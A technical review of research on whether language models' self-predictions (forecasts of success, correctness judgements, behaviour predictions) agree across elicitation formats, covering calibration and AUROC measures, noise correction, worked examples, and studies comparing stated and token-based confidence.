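# Do language models' predictions about themselves agree across question formats and kinds of task?

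## The kinds of self-prediction and how to measure their agreement

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and so do agents, which are programs in which a model works through a long job by itself, reading files and running commands. People can ask a model whether it will manage a task, what it would do in some situation, or whether the answer it has just given is right. A self-prediction is any statement or measurable signal by which a model estimates its own success, behaviour or correctness. Much of the research on self-predictions uses the term metacognition, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes as the human ability to monitor, assess and regulate one's own thinking.

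Users rely on a model's self-predictions to decide which jobs to give it and which results to check, and these decisions are harder when two self-predictions about the same job differ. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. Before starting, the model gives itself a 70% chance of success. After writing the fix, it gives a 90% chance that the fix is right. The programmer then offers a bet on the result, and the model declines. The programmer now has to decide whether to act on the 70%, the 90% or the refusal.

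Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They asked several agents running on the same model how likely a software fix was to work. The agent that studied the problem before any coding gave 72%, the agent that reviewed the finished fix gave 92%, and a reviewer told to look for bugs gave 85%. The fix failed. In another case, the estimate rose from 45% before the work to 82% after it, and that fix also failed. We would need results from many tasks to know how far to trust each kind of estimate, because even when a 92% estimate is perfectly calibrated, 8 in 100 such fixes fail.

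Whether the refusal is inconsistent with the model's stated confidence depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and a withdrawal scores 0, a model whose chance of being right is c can expect c − λ(1 − c) points from answering. Answering is therefore worthwhile only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). A model that is 90% confident should decline any bet where the possible loss is more than nine times the possible gain, and a model that is 70% confident should decline when the loss is more than about 2.3 times the gain. If the programmer's bet carried a penalty of 5, the threshold would be .83, so the refusal would be consistent with the 70% estimate but not with the 90% one.

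### Forecasts, behaviour predictions and correctness judgements

The bug-fix case mixes different kinds of question. A forecast of success estimates, before an attempt, the chance that the model will succeed. It answers questions like "How likely are you to fix this bug?" A correctness judgement estimates the chance that an existing answer or solution is right, and answers questions like "How likely is it that this fix is correct?" Kadavath and colleagues studied early versions of both in 2022. A behaviour prediction is a model's statement of what it would do in a described situation, such as whether it would change a correct answer if a user insisted the answer was wrong.

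A forecast and a correctness judgement rest on different information. The forecasting agents that Kaddour and colleagues used could read the code but could not change or run it, while the reviewing agents also saw the proposed fix. A forecast also estimates how often a model will solve a task, while a correctness judgement estimates whether one particular attempt succeeded. If a model solves a task in 7 attempts out of 10, the ideal forecast is 70%, but the ideal correctness judgement is close to 100% after each successful attempt and close to 0% after each failed one. A model can therefore forecast 70% and later give an attempt a 90% chance of being correct without contradicting itself. Coherence does require the later judgements to average out at the earlier forecast. If nearly every task with a 70% forecast later gets a 90% judgement, the forecasts, the judgements or both are inaccurate.

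To check a behaviour prediction, which has no answer key, a researcher has to put the model into the situation and count how often it does what it predicted, preferably over many runs because a model's output varies. Steyvers and Peters mention 2024 work by Binder and colleagues suggesting that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model's. Asking a model "Would you accept a bet at five to one?" gets a behaviour prediction, while offering it the bet gets the behaviour itself.

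### Elicitation formats

Researchers can obtain a model's self-prediction for any of these questions in several ways, called elicitation formats. The table shows six of them for the bug fix.

| Format | What the researcher does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | Asks "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that this fix is correct?" | A level and an order |
| Yes or no | Asks "Is this fix correct?" | Two groups of tasks |
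| Token probability | Reads the probability that the model assigns to "true", or to the words of its own answer | A finely graded score |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Runs the model ten times and counts matching answers | A share between 0 and 1 |
| Choice between two questions | Asks "Which of these two bugs are you more likely to fix?" | An order without a level |
| Bet or withdrawal | Offers 1 point for a correct fix and a penalty for a wrong one | A position above or below a threshold, or a stake |

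Stated confidence, a probability that the model writes out in words or digits, is the easiest kind of self-prediction to collect. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the prompt repeats the question and the model's full answer and asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Models use far fewer values than such a scale offers. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) asked two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, for their confidence in individual words of a translation. Both models gave only multiples of 0.1, and Aya23 gave mostly multiples of 0.2. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which more than three quarters of the answers on a 0–100 scale fell on three values. Scores this coarse produce ties, which hide any finer difference between two tasks.

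Token confidence is a score that the researcher computes from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of an answer. One version, P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of "true". Another version uses the tokens of the original answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a common formula for it, the geometric mean of the token probabilities p₁ to pₘ:

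token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Three tokens with probabilities of .90, .80 and .50 give a score of .71. Taking the root keeps a long answer from scoring low just because it is long. But a low score does not always mean that an error is likely. Marashian and colleagues point out that when a model translates, it may divide its probability between two synonyms, either of which would be right.

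To measure agreement among repeated samples, a researcher asks the model the same question n times and divides the count of the most common answer by n. If seven out of ten answers match, the score is .70. This score applies to the most common answer, which may differ from the one the user received. Such a mismatch breaks what Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, call the alignment rule, which requires stated confidence, token confidence and the label "right" or "wrong" to all refer to the same answer to the same question. Otherwise, two scores may differ only because they describe different answers.

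Bets attach a consequence to confidence, at least a nominal one. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models staked an invented currency on their predictions. Predictions backed by up to 1,000 coins were correct 74% of the time, and 168 of the 170 backed by 40,000 coins or more were correct. Results for withdrawing an answer are less orderly. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer as high as 100 points and found that models almost never withdrew, even when their stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, ten models made decisions that matched their stated confidence in between 12% and 62% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. In Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models answered and stated their confidence before learning that they could withhold the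 answer from a user. They then withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers, depending on the model and the questions. The studies differ in too many ways to show what caused this contrast, but it is a reason not to treat withdrawal as a direct sign of doubt.

Asking a model which of two questions it is more likely to get right doesn't measure how likely it thinks it is to get either one right. A model could pick the easier of two bugs every time and still badly misjudge how many it will fix.

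The kind of self-prediction and the question format are separate variables in a test. In the bug-fix case, the kind changed from a forecast (70%) to a correctness judgement (90%), and then the format changed from a number to a bet, which the model refused. A researcher who compared only the 70% with the refusal couldn't tell whether the kind or the format caused the difference. It is cleaner to ask for forecasts and judgements in one format, then for one kind of self-prediction in several formats, always on the same tasks.

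### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its success rate. A well-calibrated model succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates successes from failures, regardless of how high the confidence is on average.

The simplest check on calibration is overconfidence:

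overconfidence = mean predicted success rate − actual success rate

Kaddour and colleagues report that reviewing agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, predicted success 73% of the time on average, while the model's fixes succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Its overconfidence was .38. An average like this can conceal errors that cancel out, as when a model overrates its chances on hard tasks and underrates them on easy ones. Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents the cancelling between groups. The researcher sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, often ten, and averages the gaps:

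ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |success rate in the group − mean confidence in the group|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. With S successes and F failures there are S × F pairs to compare:

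AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / (S × F)

A value of .5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Steyvers and Peters show a value of .778 for GPT-3.5, an older model, on a multiple-choice test.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give an example of perfect discrimination with very poor calibration. Someone rates every correct response at 100% and every wrong one at 99%. Discrimination is perfect because every correct response gets a higher rating than every wrong one, but if half the responses are wrong, overconfidence is .495. Conversely, a model that succeeds at 60% of its tasks and says "60%" every time has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of .5, so its predictions don't help a user decide which tasks to check.

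Poor calibration is much easier to fix. With a record of past results, a user can map the stated probabilities onto more realistic ones. When Kaddour and colleagues did this for the reviewing agents on GPT-5.2-Codex, ECE fell from .42 to .01. Such a mapping keeps the tasks in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC of those predictions at .58. AUROC can therefore help detect changes of order. Kim and Kang measured the token confidence of identical answers after two different prompts, and the average AUROC rose from .568 with one to .757 with the other. Rescaling could not have caused that increase, so the prompt must have changed how the answers ranked by confidence.

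AUROC can also make a nearly useless signal look passable. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the models stated maximum confidence in all but 3 to 13% of responses, yet AUROC was between .527 and .683. The few lower ratings carried some information, but a user would still see the same confidence figure for the great majority of questions.

Different measures of discrimination can also favour different formats. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares three formats on 50 questions from GPQA, a hard science test. Agreement among repeated samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at .31, against .21 for stated confidence and .19 for P(True). But on a second measure, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the error rate as less confident answers are added, stated confidence did better than agreement, at .30 against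 .44 (lower is better). All these differences are within wide margins of error, so 50 questions are too few to show which format is best.

### Four senses of agreement

Researchers and users mean at least four things when they say that two self-predictions agree.

The weakest form of agreement is having the same average. If a model's forecasts and its correctness judgements both average 65%, both give the same estimate of how many of a hundred tasks will succeed. But the averages don't show which tasks will succeed.

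The order of the tasks matters when a user is deciding which ones to delegate. Two self-predictions agree in this sense if the tasks that rank high on one also rank high on the other. A correlation across tasks measures this agreement. Pearson's correlation uses the predicted values and Spearman's uses their ranks; both range from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relation. A user who wants to replace one self-prediction with another, such as a review that takes a lot of compute with a forecast that takes little, needs either this kind of agreement or evidence that the substitute works as well on its own.

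Someone choosing between models cares whether different kinds of self-prediction rank them in the same order, for example whether a model that forecasts better than another also judges correctness better. AUROC is a risky basis for such rankings because it depends on how well each model does the task. Servajean and Servajean explain that the information that lets a model answer correctly is also available for judging the answer, so a model with better answers can earn a higher AUROC without using its information any better. *The future of metacognition research* reports that AUROC also varies with task performance in people, although it is independent of their average confidence. Psychologists correct for this with the M-ratio, which is the task skill an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, divided by the skill the person or model actually showed. A ratio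 of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the available information.

The correction can change how models rank. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Cacioli in which AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders. But the M-ratio may not give a stable ranking either. *Measuring metacognitive performance* found that in people, its reliability from one session to the next was quite poor at standard numbers of trials, and a ranking based on an unreliable measure will shift when someone repeats the study. Comparing only a few models adds to the problem, since two unrelated measures will rank four models identically by chance one time in 24.

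Agreement can also mean that training in one format improves another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method for stated confidence that also improved a token-based and a sample-based score. On benchmarks like those used in training, the AUROC of the token-based score rose from .836 to .877 and the ECE of the sample-based score fell from .176 to .097. These gains were to be expected, because both scores derive from the stated confidence. One is computed from the probabilities of the tokens that express it, and the other averages it over the runs that gave the most common answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried a more demanding experiment, which linked two separate signals. It trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to state a confidence that matched the agreement among its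 repeated samples. The preregistered test gave a negative result, and a partly positive result came from analysis done afterward, which is weaker evidence.

### A worked example

Two self-predictions can have equal scores but disagree about individual tasks, as an example with eight invented tasks shows. The model succeeds on tasks 1 to 4 and fails on tasks 5 to 8.

| Task | Outcome | Forecast before | Judgement after |
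|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | .90 | .55 |
| 2 | Success | .80 | .70 |
| 3 | Success | .70 | .80 |
| 4 | Success | .55 | .90 |
| 5 | Failure | .75 | .40 |
| 6 | Failure | .60 | .50 |
| 7 | Failure | .50 | .60 |
| 8 | Failure | .40 | .75 |

Both columns average .65 and the success rate is .50, so overconfidence is .15 in each. The four successes and four failures form 16 pairs for calculating AUROC. Among the forecasts for the successes, .90 and .80 are higher than the forecasts for all four failures, .70 is higher than three of them, and .55 is higher than two. The success therefore has the higher forecast in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of .81. The judgements also give 13 of 16.

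Pearson's correlation compares the two columns task by task. We subtract each column's mean, .65, from its entries, multiply the two differences for each task and add up the products, which gives −.07. The squared differences add up to .195 in each column, so the correlation is −.07/.195, or about −.36. Tasks that rank high on the forecast tend to rank low on the judgement.

The four successes received the same scores in both columns (.90, .80, .70 and .55), but assigned to different tasks, and the four failures also share one set of scores. ECE, AUROC and every other measure that uses only pairs of confidence and outcome must be equal for the two columns, so none of them can reveal the difference. A user who accepts every task with a score of at least .70 would notice it. They would accept tasks 1, 2, 3 and 5 on the forecast and tasks 2, 3, 4 and 8 on the judgement. Each set contains three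 successes and one failure, but only tasks 2 and 3 are in both.

Disagreement of this sort can be useful. The average of the two columns runs from .725 to .75 for the successes and from .55 to .575 for the failures, so it separates them perfectly, which neither column does alone. A programmer with such a record would do better to average the 70% and the 90% than to choose between them. Real data will rarely separate so cleanly, but averaging still helps wherever two scores are each informative and have different errors.

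Marashian and colleagues found something close to the example in practice. They compared five ways of asking a model for its confidence with two internal signals, one of them token probability, on translations from English into five languages. Stated and internal confidence were about equally weak at finding mistranslated words. Their average F1 scores, which combine the share of errors caught with the share of flagged words that were actually wrong, all lay between .10 and .17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the highest average correlation between a stated and an internal measure was .13 for Aya23 and .17 for Llama3-70B. Two measures that barely track the truth can easily be this weakly correlated, because they have little accurate information in common.

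### Correcting a correlation for noise

A low correlation may also come from noise in the measurements, which limits how closely a model's confidence ratings can agree with any other measure. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models to rate the same fixed answers again with equivalent prompts. The ratings changed by .043 to .084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of decisions changed at a threshold of .80.

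The mechanism is simple. Treat each score as a stable part plus random noise. A correlation divides a measure of how two scores vary together by a measure of how much each varies alone. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast cells, spells out the consequence: independent errors cancel on average above the line and do not cancel below it, so the ratio shrinks towards zero. The amount of shrinkage depends on reliability, the share of a score's variance that is stable. Researchers estimate it by measuring the same thing twice and correlating the results. The correction, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is

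corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose forecasts and correctness judgements correlate at .30 and each has a reliability of .60. Dividing .30 by the square root of .60 × .60, which is .60, gives a corrected correlation of .50. The underlying agreement is therefore moderate, though the raw correlation looked weak. *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs* reports similar values in real data from tests of human attention, where correlations of about .3 rise to about .5 after correction, with reliabilities between .46 and .66. Correction never changes the sign of a correlation, so at reliabilities of .60, the −.36 in the worked example would become −.60.

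The size of the correction for unreliability depends on what counts as a repeated measurement. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes the stability of a score when the same prompt is repeated, its stability when the prompt is reworded without changing the meaning, and the coherence of several questions about one quality. A model set to always choose its most probable token will answer an identical prompt almost identically, so its reliability will be near 1 and the correction will be very small, even though rewording the prompt can still change the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) correlates the confidences that one model gives under different wordings and finds that larger models are more stable. Reliability across wordings is usually the fairer measure for testing whether two formats agree, because a study that compares formats also changes the wording.

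When there are many runs, researchers can estimate a measure's reliability by splitting the runs in half and correlating the halves. Each half is noisier than the full set, so they adjust the result with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this for a measure of how far irrelevant text changes a model's accuracy on each question. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the halves correlated at .60 or more, which gives an adjusted reliability of at least .75. At that reliability, a true correlation of .30 between two models would still have appeared as at least .22. The observed correlations were near zero, so noise alone could not explain them. This check is also useful for self-predictions. Researchers can calculate how large a correlation would still appear despite the noise, then compare it with the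 one they observed.

A reliability check sometimes rules out noise in only one of the two measures. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the models' descriptions of themselves had split-half reliabilities between .927 and .995. Unstable self-descriptions therefore cannot explain the paper's reported gap between self-report and behaviour, though unstable measurements of behaviour still might.

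The corrected correlation is often very uncertain. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated realistic data with a true correlation of .80 and got corrected values from .38 to 1.72, although no true correlation can exceed 1. Researchers should report the raw correlation and both reliabilities alongside the corrected value, and treat any value above 1 as a sign that they need more data. In the translation result, if each measure had a reliability of only .50, the correlation of .17 would correct to .34, which is still far too low to treat the measures as interchangeable.

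### Agreement through a shared error

Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. If the two measures share an error, the correlation between them rises, and repeating the measurements does not reveal the problem. Lin notes more generally that reliability reflects the absence of random error, so it can stay high even when every score is biased in the same direction.

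A model that has learned a false fact will tend to give the same wrong answer each time, with high token confidence and high stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three further samples for each answer. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three samples repeated the wrong answer. The other made eight errors, and in two of them all three samples did so. The counts are small, but for six of the seventeen errors, asking again would have wrongly reassured a user.

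The shared element can be a tendency rather than a fact. Kumaran compared how well stated confidence predicted whether an answer was right and whether the model would later stand by it. When models rated their confidence on a labelled scale, the AUROC for standing by the answer was .05 to .26 higher than the AUROC for correctness in eight combinations of model and question set. Token confidence showed no reliable gap. Kumaran then removed from stated confidence everything it had in common with token confidence. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it predicted correctness at near chance. Stated confidence and the later decision to keep or withdraw an answer can therefore agree partly because both reflect a readiness to commit that has little to do with being right.

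Different models can also agree with each other and be wrong. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models, before any coding, to predict whether a fix would pass. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When instructed to look for bugs in the finished fix, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Correlations across tasks can also arise from shared difficulty, meaning that some tasks are hard for every model.

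Distinguishing useful agreement from shared error requires knowing which tasks succeeded. One check is to list the failures and count how many received high confidence on both measures. In the worked example, with a threshold of .70, task 5 failed despite a high forecast and task 8 failed despite a high judgement, but no failed task scored high on both. Requiring both scores to reach .70 leaves only tasks 2 and 3, which succeeded. In the trivia test, by contrast, requiring the samples to agree would not have filtered out any of the unanimous errors.

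## Reading confidence in a finished answer in different ways

Elicitation formats are easiest to compare on a finished answer, because the researcher can keep the question, the answer and its label ("right" or "wrong") fixed and change only the way of reading confidence. Many experiments instead take the two scores from different prompts, and the second prompt often changes the answer as well. When Kim and Kang asked the same models for a short guess with one prompt, and for a guess plus a probability with another, the wording of the answers differed on 60% of the questions. On those questions, two scores collected that way would break the alignment rule.

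### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang avoided the problem by collecting each answer only once. They asked a model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, stored both, and graded the guess. Then they fed the guess back to the model after different pieces of text and recorded the probability the model gave each token of the guess. This works with any text because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The four question sets covered trivia, school science, common misconceptions, and four subjects from MMLU, a broad exam. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had between 734 and 1,155 answers.

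Suppose the question is who wrote *Middlemarch* and the stored guess is "George Eliot". In the context Kim and Kang call bare, the user's message contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's reply starts with the name. In the second context, "Answer:" is at the start of the reply instead, just before the name. The third is the original context, in which the user's message asks for a guess and a probability, and the name comes after "Guess:", where the model first wrote it.

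The AUROC of token confidence was .568 in the bare context, .549 in the second context and .757 in the original context. The AUROC of stated confidence was .702 in all three, because the stored numbers never changed. From the same answers, a researcher who used the bare context would conclude that stated confidence is the better signal, while one who used the original context would conclude that token confidence is. The better signal changed with the context in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those the lead was outside the margin of error in both contexts.

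Calibration changed just as much, even though the mean ECE of token confidence was almost the same in the bare context (.309) and the original one (.308). Mean token confidence rose from .149 in the bare context to .732 in the original. Token confidence was below the models' accuracy in 18 combinations in the bare context and above it in all 20 in the original, so underconfidence gave way to overconfidence of about the same average size. Which context gave better calibration depended on how often the model was right. Where accuracy was below .5, the original context never gave better calibration.

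### Which part of the prompt matters

To find the cause, Kim and Kang added the parts of the original prompt one at a time and scored the same answers after each version. The table gives the AUROC of token confidence, averaged over the 20 combinations.

| User's message | Reply starts with "Answer:" | Reply starts with "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | .549 | .611 |
| Question and a request for a short guess only | .722 | .719 |
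| Original prompt without the request for a probability | .742 | .759 |
| Original prompt | .709 | .757 |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a short guess. Asking for a probability adds nothing when the reply starts with "Guess:" and lowers the score slightly when it starts with "Answer:". Reporting only that token scores came from a prompt "without a confidence request" is therefore not enough, because the first two rows both fit that description.

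A likely explanation is that a chat model given only a question tends to answer in a sentence. Its reply might begin with "*Middlemarch* was written by", so the probability that the reply begins with "George" is low even if the model would name George Eliot every time. Token confidence in the bare context would then depend on the expected form of the reply as well as its content. Results from multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Even the simplest multiple-choice prompt asked for a single letter, and changing the context moved the ECE comparison by less than .06 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the comparison moved by .148 on one question set and .343 on the other.

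In four larger open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the shift was at least as large as in the small models. Kim and Kang tested no closed models.

Anyone who uses token confidence to decide which answers to show should therefore measure it under the prompt that produced the answer, and set the threshold under that same prompt. Corrections for overconfidence don't transfer between contexts either. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction in one context and applied it in the other, the mean squared error of the corrected scores rose by .05 to .15, from a starting level between .17 and .20.

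### Why the early comparisons conflicted

Studies from 2023 and 2024 reached three different conclusions about which confidence signal to trust. The models they tested are long out of date, but much of the disagreement comes from how the studies made their comparisons.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) favoured stated confidence. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of .024, against .078 for what the paper called the model's own probability. Tian and colleagues measured that probability as the share of ten samples that gave the most common answer, rather than as token confidence, because the companies did not offer token probabilities for many of these models. Stated confidence was also not always better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct. On a measure that tracks accuracy as the least confident answers are removed,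 the sampled share did slightly better for GPT-4 on the same trivia questions (.950 against .937) and clearly better for Claude 1 (.915 against .839).

*Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found that token confidence did better than stated confidence, especially on less common questions. The models could state only "certain" or "uncertain", so Ni and colleagues converted token confidence into the same two verdicts, using the cut-off that worked best on a separate fifth of the questions. The stated verdicts were not tuned in this way. On questions asking for the child of a named person, ChatGPT's token verdict matched the outcome 88% of the time and its stated verdict 68%. But ChatGPT answered only 13% of these questions correctly, so always answering "uncertain" would have matched the outcome 87% of the time.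 Nearly all of token confidence's apparent advantage on less common questions could come from tuning the cut-off to a low success rate.

The same study shows how grouping can exaggerate agreement. The rank correlation between ChatGPT's stated and token confidence was .22 across individual questions drawn from Google searches, but .95 after Ni and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by token confidence and averaged within each. The higher correlation describes a general trend and gives little information about whether the two signals agree on any one answer.

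In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that agreement among repeated samples helped to identify wrong answers, while stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. No method was consistently best. The three studies thus compared stated confidence with different measures (a sampled share, a token score with a tuned cut-off, and agreement among samples), and they never disagreed about the same question. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 such comparisons from 12 papers. In nine, the measure compared with stated confidence came from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and in six it came from one that did. In four cases, the paper did not fully describe the context.

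### What moves stated confidence

Stated confidence can be measured without choosing a context for reading token probabilities, but it can change with the form of the answer. Kim and Kang tested this by writing an answer into the model's reply after "Guess:" and letting the model supply only the probability. For trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the standard form of the correct answer received .114 more confidence than the first alternative listed. The standard form was also much closer to how the models wrote their own answers, so familiarity may partly explain the difference.

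Whether the answer was right mattered less. A correct answer received only .056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one that another model had given to the same question. The two received the same confidence in 46% of these pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. The models could still reject an answer of the wrong type. They gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average confidence of .183, compared with roughly .8 for correct answers.

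*Calibration Is Not Enough* reports a similar result for 11 models, including GPT-4o. The experimenters sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence given to answers with different meanings. On a scale where 0 means confidence is the same whatever the answer means, stated confidence scored .03 on science questions and .07 on questions about lesser-known facts. P(True) scored .18 and .25.

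A simulation in the same paper shows how such an unresponsive signal can still score well. A hypothetical estimator is given the difficulty of each question but not the answer. Its calibration is nearly perfect and its AUROC is .83, because easy questions get more right answers than hard ones. Stated confidence may work partly like this. If so, it can help a user decide which questions to check, but it is a poor guide to which of two answers to the same question is right.

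#### Whose answer it is

Models' confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, placed each of the four options either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, and asked for the model's confidence in three formats. Across six open models, confidence in the same option was higher when it appeared as the model's own answer, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a choice of words from "very low" to "very high".

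They repeated the test on GPT-5.2, one of the few frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) in this literature. The differences were 8, 11 and 22 points, so the effect is not confined to small open models, though it was much weaker in two of the three formats. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since the request for a percentage used "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

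Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which reduced ECE. This is a sensible way to lower inflated confidence, but it doesn't follow that the model becomes better at spotting its errors. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence in every answer also tends to reduce ECE. The study reports no AUROC, which would show whether error detection improved. Confidence also remained much too high. Only one of four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. In the open models they totaled 198% to 315%, depending on the format, when the options appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

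#### Scale and wording

The numbers on the scale matter too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on different scales. Every model had a higher M-ratio on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100, though the gain for GPT-5.2 was small (.95 against .92). A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. Raising the lower end to 60 was worse, because the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of using the whole new range, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to .69. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range, which suggests that the models' habit of using round numbers interferes with following the instructions.

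Studies of how wording affects stated confidence seem to disagree because they changed different parts of the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* varied the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and stated confidence in equivalent answers typically varied by only .01 or .02. Meyer and colleagues varied the request for a rating, and individual ratings moved by several times as much. Stated confidence will also vary little if a model gives 95% almost every time.

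Wording that carries a message about confidence has a larger effect. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, used models to judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8% when it was warned that it had been overconfident in the past and told to reason before deciding. Differences in wording between two studies of "stated confidence" may therefore change the results by more than the effect either study is measuring.

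### How far apart the two scores lie

On hard questions, a small model's stated confidence can be much higher than its token confidence. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two on the same questions for five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, where the models answered between 16% and 29% of the questions correctly, mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token confidence. Rewording the confidence request did not change the direction of the result for any model. On four easier tests, the difference in calibration was small or mixed, and stated confidence sometimes had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). The gap between the two formats therefore depends partly on the task, and a gap measured on easy questions can't be used to estimate the gap on hard ones.

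Even "token confidence" has more than one definition. For a multiple-choice question, it can mean the raw probability of the chosen letter, or that probability divided by the total probability of all the permitted letters. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed ECE by .149 on average. In the most extreme case, ECE was .891 by the first definition and .066 by the second.

Token probabilities and stated confidence often can't be compared in frontier models. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never returned token probabilities and Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro, which leaves OpenAI's GPT models. Hsiao compared four of these, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, as judges of summaries. Agreement with human experts improved steadily from one generation to the next with stated confidence, but went up and down with a token-based score. This suggests that the old advice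 to prefer token probabilities no longer holds. However, the test did not keep the answer fixed. The token method asked for a rating on a numerical scale, while the stated method asked for "true" or "false" plus a confidence, so the prompt and the judgement changed along with the format.

Frontier models' stated confidence has become better calibrated, but the improvement may come entirely from higher accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ECE fell from .124 for Claude Opus 4.1 to .069 for Claude Opus 4.6, while accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* explains that higher accuracy alone can lower ECE. If two models always say 95%, and one is right 65% of the time and the other 85%, their ECEs are .30 and .10. One remedy the paper proposes is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.

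### Signs that a comparison has failed

The most common warning about confidence scores is that they bunch near the top, and those of newer models still do. GPT-5.2 rated its confidence "95" on 42% of Dai and Wang's questions and was right on 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence "100" on 68% and was right on 79% of those. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more in one condition. Its average confidence in those answers was 98.5%, and 83% of them were correct. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. When scores are bunched near the top, a low correlation with another format may show only that one of the two sets of scores hardly varies.

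Missing scores are harder to notice, because they drop out before anyone computes a result. Under one of Karmakar and Chatterjee's prompts, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence figure in fewer than 1% of its replies on two of the five tests, and in about 5% on a third. Under most other prompts it nearly always gave one. An average over prompts would have shown a moderate rate of readable figures and hidden this failure. Refusals have a similar effect. In *ConfidenceBench*, the result for GPT-5 Mini is based on 527 responses, while the results for several other models are based on 600, so the models were not all scored on the same set.

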